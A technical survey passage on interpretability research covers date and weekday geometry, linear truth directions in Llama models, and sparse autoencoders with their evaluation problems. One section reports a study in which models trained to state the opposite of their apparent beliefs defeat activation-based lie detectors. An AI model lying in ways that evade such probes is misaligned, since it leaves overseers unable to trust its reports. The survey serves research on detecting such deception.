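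The curve also matters for interventions. In the example, adding (1, 0) to the activation for 1985 gives (1, 0), which represents no year, because 2020 is at (1, 1). Modell therefore steered the model with points on the fitted curve. For each of 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a multiple of φ(z) for a target year z to the activation of the title's last token. He then measured the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the work's release with a year within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Except for targets in the 1950s, it hardly changed the probability that the model would give any year.

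This is better evidence that the model uses the representation than the neuron ablation was, because steering moved the model's answer to a chosen date. The control was far from complete, and Modell did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line, so the experiment does not show that the curvature itself affects the model's answers. He did not try steering with places.

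Representations of this kind are a problem for the definition of alignment in which every machine variable must steadily rise or fall with one concept. In (t, t²), the first coordinate meets this requirement but the second does not, since a value of 0.25 could mean either 1967 or 2002. Taken strictly, the representation would fail the definition even though anyone could read the year from its first coordinate. Researchers can avoid this by applying the definition only to the readout (1, 0), but then the claim is about a direction they selected rather than everything the model represents about time.

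### Days on a circle

The circle of weekdays is a harder case. If the seven days are equally spaced, the readout of day k along a direction at angle a is cos(2πk/7 − a), which rises for part of the week and falls for the rest. A linear probe can still identify a single day. Along Monday's direction, the readout is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 for Saturday and Wednesday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. But the readout also differs between Tuesday and Thursday, although neither day is Monday, so it does not track only whether the day is Monday.

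In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when two dimensions form a single feature. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates are statistically independent or are never active at the same time. They suggest latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent coordinates. A circle is irreducible because, whatever the rotation, when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is.

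*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used groups of similar SAE directions to find circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use these circles, it gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8, about the number expected from guessing. A model can therefore represent days in a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

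In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to points off the circle, Mistral's answer still depended mainly on the angle. The plane therefore contains the information about the day that the models use. This does not show that the models add days by rotating around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept on a circle but does not use the circle to compute the answer.

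The two groups also disagree about whether the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues concluded that it does, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

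They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday's activation halfway to the next day along the circle. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction from late times to early ones, changed it by 1.8 hours, so the model represents time of day almost entirely outside that plane. When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than falling between them.

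In natural text, the activations for days at first seemed scattered all around the plane. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts, each ending in a day, and made seven versions of each excerpt, one for every day. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven versions together, and once they subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Since there are only seven days, this may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

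The circle meets the looser, block-wise definition of alignment if a person can predict what a change in it will do. On this evidence, someone could predict the effect of moving one full step around the circle, but half a step would not mean "noon" or "either Monday or Tuesday". A fitted curve can therefore suggest concepts that the model does not represent there.

### A direction for truth

Whether a statement is true depends on the whole statement and on the world, so truth is more abstract than a date or a place. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied truth in the same Llama-2 models. Marks and Tegmark wanted simple, uncontroversial statements, so that a failure could not be due to the model's ignorance. Their data sets include sentences such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. They made others by inserting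 "not" or by joining two statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed more varied statements from earlier research.

To decide which activations to study, they asked the 13B model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Toronto. The activations that affected the answer were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (especially the full stop), and at the point where the model gives its answer. Those at the end of the statement come after the model has processed all of it, so they could represent whether it is true.

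In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups within each curated data set when these activations were plotted on their two main axes of variation. The direction of separation was often, but not always, similar across data sets. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one would get the other backwards. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent superficial properties of statements and larger models represent more abstract ones, perhaps including truth.

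Probes transferred well in the larger models. Those trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which have a different topic and sentence structure.

### The difference between the means

Marks and Tegmark also proposed a very simple probe. If μ₊ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones, the direction is

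θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

This method is called mass-mean probing. To classify an activation x from a new data set, the probe centres the data and computes θ·x. For statements of the same kind as those in training, it uses the corrected product (Σ⁻¹θ)·x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes.

The network that represents *in France* and *in French* as (F + L, L) shows what the correction does. If the two properties are independent, places in France differ from other places by θ = (1, 0) on average. But θ·x equals F + L, which mixes place with language. Within each class, differences in language make the activations vary mainly along (1, 1). Multiplying θ by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on that direction and, if there is only a little other noise, gives a vector nearly proportional to (1, −1), whose dot product with x is F.

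Mass-mean probing thus gives both the displacement that changes the concept, θ, and the rule for reading it, Σ⁻¹θ. If an invertible linear map transforms the activations, a refitted probe that includes the Σ⁻¹ correction gives the same readout as before, but one that uses θ alone may not. Logistic regression finds only a rule for reading the concept. With unlimited data and equal covariances in the two classes, this rule has the same direction as Σ⁻¹θ, and we have no reason to expect that adding that direction to an activation will change the concept cleanly.

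### Why "not" broke earlier probes

Several groups had already reported probes for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed in basic ways, for instance on statements containing "not". According to Marks and Tegmark, an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues had similar problems. The probes had apparently detected something correlated with truth in their training data rather than truth itself.

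One candidate is close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and N be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Association then corresponds to the product TN. Suppose the model represents both truth and association, as the pair (T, TN).

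Ordinary statements have N = 1, so the true ones lie at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1). Either coordinate separates them equally well, so a probe trained only on ordinary statements will probably weight the two equally. With equal weights, it computes T − T = 0 on a negated statement and does no better than chance. If the association, the second coordinate, is more prominent than truth in the activations, the probe will weight it more heavily and do worse than chance on negated statements. Training on ordinary and negated statements together removes the ambiguity, because only the first coordinate then predicts truth.

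The real activations show this pattern at one layer of the 13B model. True and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations separated along another almost perpendicular to it, much as (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1). Adding negated statements to the training data improved the probes, particularly on negated statements about a different subject.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, also concluded that truth occupies at least two dimensions, and used this to explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found. One of their directions generalised to new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies. They tested only a limited number of statement types and did not intervene on the two-dimensional subspace while a model was running. More varied statements might reveal further dimensions, which could differ between models.

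A model can have a readable truth direction even if the most obvious direction mixes truth with other concepts. A researcher who tests only ordinary statements cannot tell these two directions apart, however accurate the probe is.

### Truth or likelihood

A language model is trained to predict likely text, and true statements are often more likely than false ones. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

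To distinguish truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes classified Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on some data sets in which truth and likelihood conflict. Truth probes did much better overall, so they must detect more than the text's probability.

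The interventions separate the two less clearly. Marks and Tegmark showed the models a false translation followed by "This statement is:", added θ to the activations they had identified, and measured how the answer changed. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If D₊ and D₋ are its averages for true and false statements, and D* is its average for false statements after the intervention, the effect is

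(D* − D₋)/(D₊ − D₋).

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it normally gives to true ones.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
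| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in every row, although the two probes were about equally accurate on these translations. High accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether a direction will change the model's behaviour. Similarly, adding "smaller than" statements to the number comparisons made the probes more accurate on translations but reduced the effect of the intervention in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

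The last row is the most troubling, because a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, with no labels for truth, made the model treat false statements as true about as well as most of the truth directions did. It was weaker at making the model treat true statements as false, with an effect of 0.27 in the 70B model, compared with 0.95 for the direction from cities and their negations. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot explain its success, but they note that truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the translations they used for this test. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the two conflict, would be more informative.

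Even if the direction were cleanly separated from likelihood, it could represent something other than truth. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the data cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### How a truth direction could arise from prediction

Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a model for detecting that a statement is false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that doing so still helps the model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, "the Earth is flat" is more likely to follow a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

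They built a miniature version of this situation. Every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "the capital of Japan", and y and y′ are attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of text it is in saves

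−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting y′. The saving is one bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network has a single layer, which averages information from the tokens so far and then normalises the result to a fixed length. Write e for the vector that marks a token as an input and u for the vector that raises its score as an output, and suppose all these vectors are at right angles. Training produces a matrix W that acts roughly as follows, with a and b positive:

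- A subject contributes We_x = −a e_x + b u_g(x). This cancels the subject's own vector and predicts its correct attribute.
- An attribute contributes the opposite, We_y = a e_x* − b u_y, where x* is the subject for which y would be correct.
- If y is correct, then x* = x and g(x) = y, so the two contributions add up to zero.
- If y is wrong, four separate vectors remain, with a combined squared length of 2a² + 2b².

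When "Paris" follows "the capital of France", for example, everything cancels. When "Rome" follows it instead, the prediction of Paris, the suppression of Rome and two input vectors remain. A false statement therefore produces a longer activation vector.

A linear probe cannot separate points near the centre from points scattered around them, because the two groups differ in length and not along any one direction. Normalisation makes the separation possible. Suppose every activation has a fixed component of size 1 along some axis, and a false statement adds a component of size 2 at right angles to it. Dividing by the length leaves the fixed component at 1 for a true statement but reduces it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, so a linear probe on that axis can tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the first attribute, the miniature network has a linear separator only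 with normalisation.

The same shrinking improves the prediction. After a true statement, the signal for "Tokyo" stays large and the network predicts it confidently. The signal shrinks after a false statement, so the probabilities spread out, as they should if the next attribute will be random. In this model, the computation that makes truth readable also adjusts the network's confidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings and attention on texts that were 99% true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the network stopped confidently predicting correct attributes in false texts. Small transformers trained on simple factual sentences in English followed the same sequence. No truth direction appeared in the fully trained networks if every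 training text was true.

There is limited evidence that real text has the required pattern. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened, 2.1% of the events were labeled as certainly not having happened, and pairs of these events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can truthfully report that an event, such as a strike, did not take place, so this clustering of non-events is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

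Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. When two false sentences came before a factual one, the probability of the correct answer was about four and a half times lower than after two true sentences. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. This supports the idea that a truth direction affects predictions, but not the specific mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their network as a proof of concept and probably not the only route. In that network, "truth" means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. A model trained on text full of a popular misconception could form the same kind of direction and place the misconception on the true side.

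### Newer models and deliberate lies

Linear probes for truth also work on some models newer than Llama-2. Ravfogel and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers of Llama-3-8B, although the statements all concerned a single relation, the language a person speaks. Valer and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B mostly predicted how those models would answer a question about truth. Neither experiment tested a direction found with one set of statements on very different ones, which was the main test in Marks and Tegmark's work.

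*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) ran a more demanding test of a related kind of probe. It evaluated four lie-detection methods, two of them based on activations, on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models.

He also tested 13 models that researchers had trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning suggested they believed. Both activation probes became much less accurate on these models, as did a method based on output probabilities. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

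Cooney's results show that a probe can work across many models and sizes and still fail when training has changed how a model comes to say something false. The results do not refute the truth direction Marks and Tegmark reported, because they studied whether statements in a prompt were factually true, while a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

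## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

A probe can find only the concepts researchers think to test, and nobody has a list of everything a language model might represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require such a list, because researchers name its directions only after training.

Many of the model's own neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which makes them hard to match to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers.

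### Why neurons mix concepts

Superposition is one explanation. Suppose a layer has two dimensions but the model needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, giving the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two registers at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none are present.

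The scheme works well if features are rare. If each of the three occurs independently on 1% of tokens, about 99% of the tokens with any feature have only one. But neither coordinate tracks a single feature, since the first responds to all three and the second to two.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can mix concepts even without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret. To explain this, they consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability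 between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The earlier examples showed only that a tidy representation and a mixed one can predict equally well. In this example, the mixed one predicts better.

### From an activation to a list of features

Bricken and colleagues' SAE processes an activation x in two steps, and a loss function scores the result.

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c). This gives one number per feature. The vector c sets a threshold for each feature, and most of the numbers should be zero.
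- The decoder computes x̂ = Wf + b. Each column of W is the direction of one feature and has length 1.
- The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m). The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the use of many features.

Without the fixed length, the SAE could evade the second term by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller.

The three features above show why the sparsity term matters. A dictionary containing d₁, d₂ and d₃ rebuilds each single-feature activation with one coefficient of 1. A dictionary containing (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) also rebuilds every activation perfectly, but it needs coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87 to make d₂, a total of 1.37. Reconstruction error is therefore the same for both, but the sparsity term is lower for the first dictionary. Sparsity thus plays a role similar to that of non-Gaussian factors in independent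 component analysis.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For a feature of strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and use TopK instead, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

### Naming the features

A person can name a feature by reading excerpts of text on which it fires, but dictionaries usually contain too many features for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an automated procedure from Bills and colleagues. A language model reads excerpts and writes a description of the feature. It then receives only the description and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on other text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

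Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The description of one feature as words containing or beginning with W scored 0.55, but "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so a description that sounds sensible can predict almost nothing about when a feature activates.

Later studies mostly use tests that need less computation. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which excerpts would make the feature fire. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the feature fires. These scores need to be compared with a baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses ten randomly chosen excerpts and four on which the feature fires, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about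 71% of the time.

### Features of a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of the neurons' activation vectors. The smallest SAE had 512 features and the largest had 131,072. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired and 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million.

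The researchers studied four features in detail, each for a kind of text that a simple program can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. For each one, they then looked for the most similar feature in a second transformer they had trained from a different seed.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's verdict | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
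|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Some of the figures are low because the programs make mistakes. The program for base64 also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature. In all but two of the sampled disagreements between the DNA feature and its program, the feature correctly responded to DNA that the program missed, such as a sequence with spaces.

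Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. Its share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5. Arabic script is a less reliable sign that the feature will fire. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where a different feature fired instead.

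No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The feature's direction has sizeable components along 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

An SAE learns from a model's activations without using its output, so it could pick up patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. To test this, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held features at high values, the model generated matching text. In a one-layer model, each feature has an almost linear effect on the token scores, so researchers can also list the tokens it promotes. The DNA feature, for example, promotes strings such as AGT and GCC.

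They acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. For a fairer sample, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged 412 ranges of activation, both weak and strong, because many neurons look consistent if one examines only the text that activates them most strongly. He scored each range from 0 to 14, giving higher scores when he had a confident, specific interpretation that fitted both the text and the promoted tokens. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

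Even blind ratings are weak evidence when they come from one member of the team that developed the method, but automated tests supported them. The language model Claude used descriptions of features to identify the tokens they promote with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They warn that explaining the rest may take a great many more features.

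### One feature becomes three

A single feature fired on all base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features, but there were three base64 features in a dictionary of 4,096. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of the three fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature helps predict the next token because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token.

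The third feature responds to base64 strings that encode readable text. It fired on some base64 strings and not others, and the researchers saw why only when they decoded them. People can name and check this property, but probably no one would have trained a probe for it, which makes it a good argument for a method that doesn't need labels.

Other splits are less appealing. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. A person would more naturally describe these with two concepts, the word and the subject. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may cause this splitting, since one feature for "the in physics" is sparser than two features that fire together. But they think the model probably does represent some of these combinations, because a combined feature allows sharper predictions.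 It can promote only the nouns likely to follow "the" in a physics text, whereas adding the separate effects of "the" and "physics" would promote every word that follows "the" and every word common in physics.

### Matching two models

Bricken and colleagues then looked for a match in the second transformer for every feature that fired often enough to study. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The difference may be partly because each feature had thousands of candidate matches, while each neuron had only 512.

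Features that fire on the same text can still affect the model's output differently. The activations of the two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on token scores had a correlation of only 0.23. Both promote Arabic tokens, and both also have many small, seemingly random effects on other tokens. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small effects to superposition and argue that they matter little, since they mostly involve tokens the model would not have predicted anyway. When they weighted each effect by the token that came next, features with similar activations usually had similar effects.

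In a commentary accompanying the paper, Neel Nanda replicated the core results on another one-layer model. He also found that more than half of his features fired very rarely, and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. This direction also appeared with other random seeds, but he could not work out what it meant. A direction can therefore be reproducible without matching any concept that people recognise.

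### Deeper and larger models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored 150 features from each of several methods on how easy they were to describe. In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than principal components, independent components, random directions or single coordinates. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer SAEs had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that later features are harder to describe from the input alone because they mainly influence the output.

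"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" describes a feature that fires on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token. Two other features respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The paper also tests whether SAE features help to locate a specific behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". The researchers replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" in a second version of this text and copied feature values from that version into the original. Copying a few SAE features moved the predictions closer to those for the "Vanessa" version than copying the same number of principal components did.

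Researchers have since trained SAEs on production models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024. The Gemma Scope project has published dictionaries with up to a million features for Google's Gemma 2 models. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope features scored well above neurons, principal components and residual-stream coordinates on automated interpretability tests.

### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

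All these comparisons involve trained models, so they do not show how much of the interpretability comes from training. Bricken and colleagues had tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer and training another SAE on the result. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

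Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. Some versions had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another had Pythia's initial weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

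Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Training made a clearer difference in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result on a one-layer transformer.

The probe baselines showed that a word's identity survives random weights. An SAE can therefore assign a direction to the vectors for "nature", and the description "the word 'nature'" will perfectly predict when that feature fires. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a matrix M gives a sum of the same number of directions, each multiplied by M.

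Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature and found a difference between trained and randomised models that the scores had not shown. A feature that fires only on "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised models it was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it.

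Karvonen and colleagues tested the same question with more of their benchmark. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, half of them on the trained model and half on the model before training. The trained model's SAEs were only slightly ahead on automated interpretability, but they did much better on three other tests:

- predicting a label, such as a person's profession, from a few features;
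- removing an unwanted cue from a classifier by setting a few features to zero;
- preserving the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

The untrained model's SAEs scored higher on another test, which measures whether removing the features for one class reduces accuracy only for that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the score depends on changes in probe accuracy and the untrained model's probes were already less accurate.

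Probes with access to the whole residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, a modest gap. The tasks include identifying the language of a document, the programming language of some code and the topic of a news article, and individual words reveal much of this information.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they may have found a gap in interpretability partly because they scored with detection instead of fuzzing. But Heap and colleagues also tried detection, including on Pythia-1B, and again got similar scores for trained and randomised models. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found that automated descriptions hardly reflect the effect of training and that some other measures do.

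### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity target.

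When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number for each activation, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

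Heap and colleagues had found near-perfect recovery on artificial data when the penalty was well chosen and the SAE had enough features. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests of this kind typically used about two features per dimension, while theirs used 32, which is closer to practice. They also note that theory gives no general guarantee that a sparse dictionary is unique. The failures they found are another case of non-identifiability, since very different dictionaries can rebuild the same data about equally well.

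The experiments on real activations used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

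The table gives the share of variance explained by JumpReLU, a design that learns a threshold for each feature, and the editing scores of another design, BatchTopK. The editing scores come from RAVEL, which tests whether changing some features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
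| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

BatchTopK scored 0.90 on automated interpretability when fully trained and 0.88 when its directions had to stay close to their random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They hypothesise that an SAE may mostly learn to select useful combinations from a large set of nearly random directions.

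The comparison is less damaging than "random" suggests, because the version that nearly equals a trained SAE can still move its directions. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some quite different direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully fixed parts fell well short on reconstruction and editing. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

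The fixed versions matched or came close to the trained SAE on one test, in which a classifier could use only the single most informative feature. With BatchTopK, the classifier was 70% accurate whether the SAE's directions were trained or fixed at random, and 65% accurate with a random encoder. Karvonen and colleagues report 65% for the same kind of test on the raw coordinates of Gemma's residual stream. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, so finding a feature that predicts "sentiment" moderately well is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated sentiment.

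Even the fixed versions used activations from a trained model. If texts with similar meanings already lie close together in those activations, a random direction with a suitable threshold may pick out a recognisable group of them. The interpretability would then be real, but it would come mostly from the model's activations rather than the particular dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement of the method itself.

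### Against linear probes

When researchers have labels for the concept they want, a supervised method usually works better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. In the editing test, a method that learned its own directions from labels scored 0.87, while the best SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments scored about 0.72 to 0.78.

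Korznikov and colleagues cite further negative results from 2025. They present a sparse probing case study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks, and work by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

A probe has an advantage over an SAE because it can use every part of an activation that helps detect one concept. An SAE must use one dictionary to represent everything in the text, and anyone who works only with its features loses whatever its reconstruction omits.

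SAEs are more useful when the right labels don't exist. Suppose the only available biographies are of male professors and female nurses. A probe trained to tell the professions apart will also learn to use gender, and more training on the same data won't correct this. With an SAE, a person can inspect the features the probe relies on and switch off those that concern gender. SAEBench includes an automated version of this procedure, which is one of the tests where SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B clearly beat those for the untrained model.

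### What a label establishes

If a description predicts a feature's activations on new text, the concept it describes can be read from the model, at least where the feature fires strongly. When a feature does not fire, that is weaker evidence that the concept is absent from the text. For example, a feature that fires only on Arabic may not fire on all Arabic.

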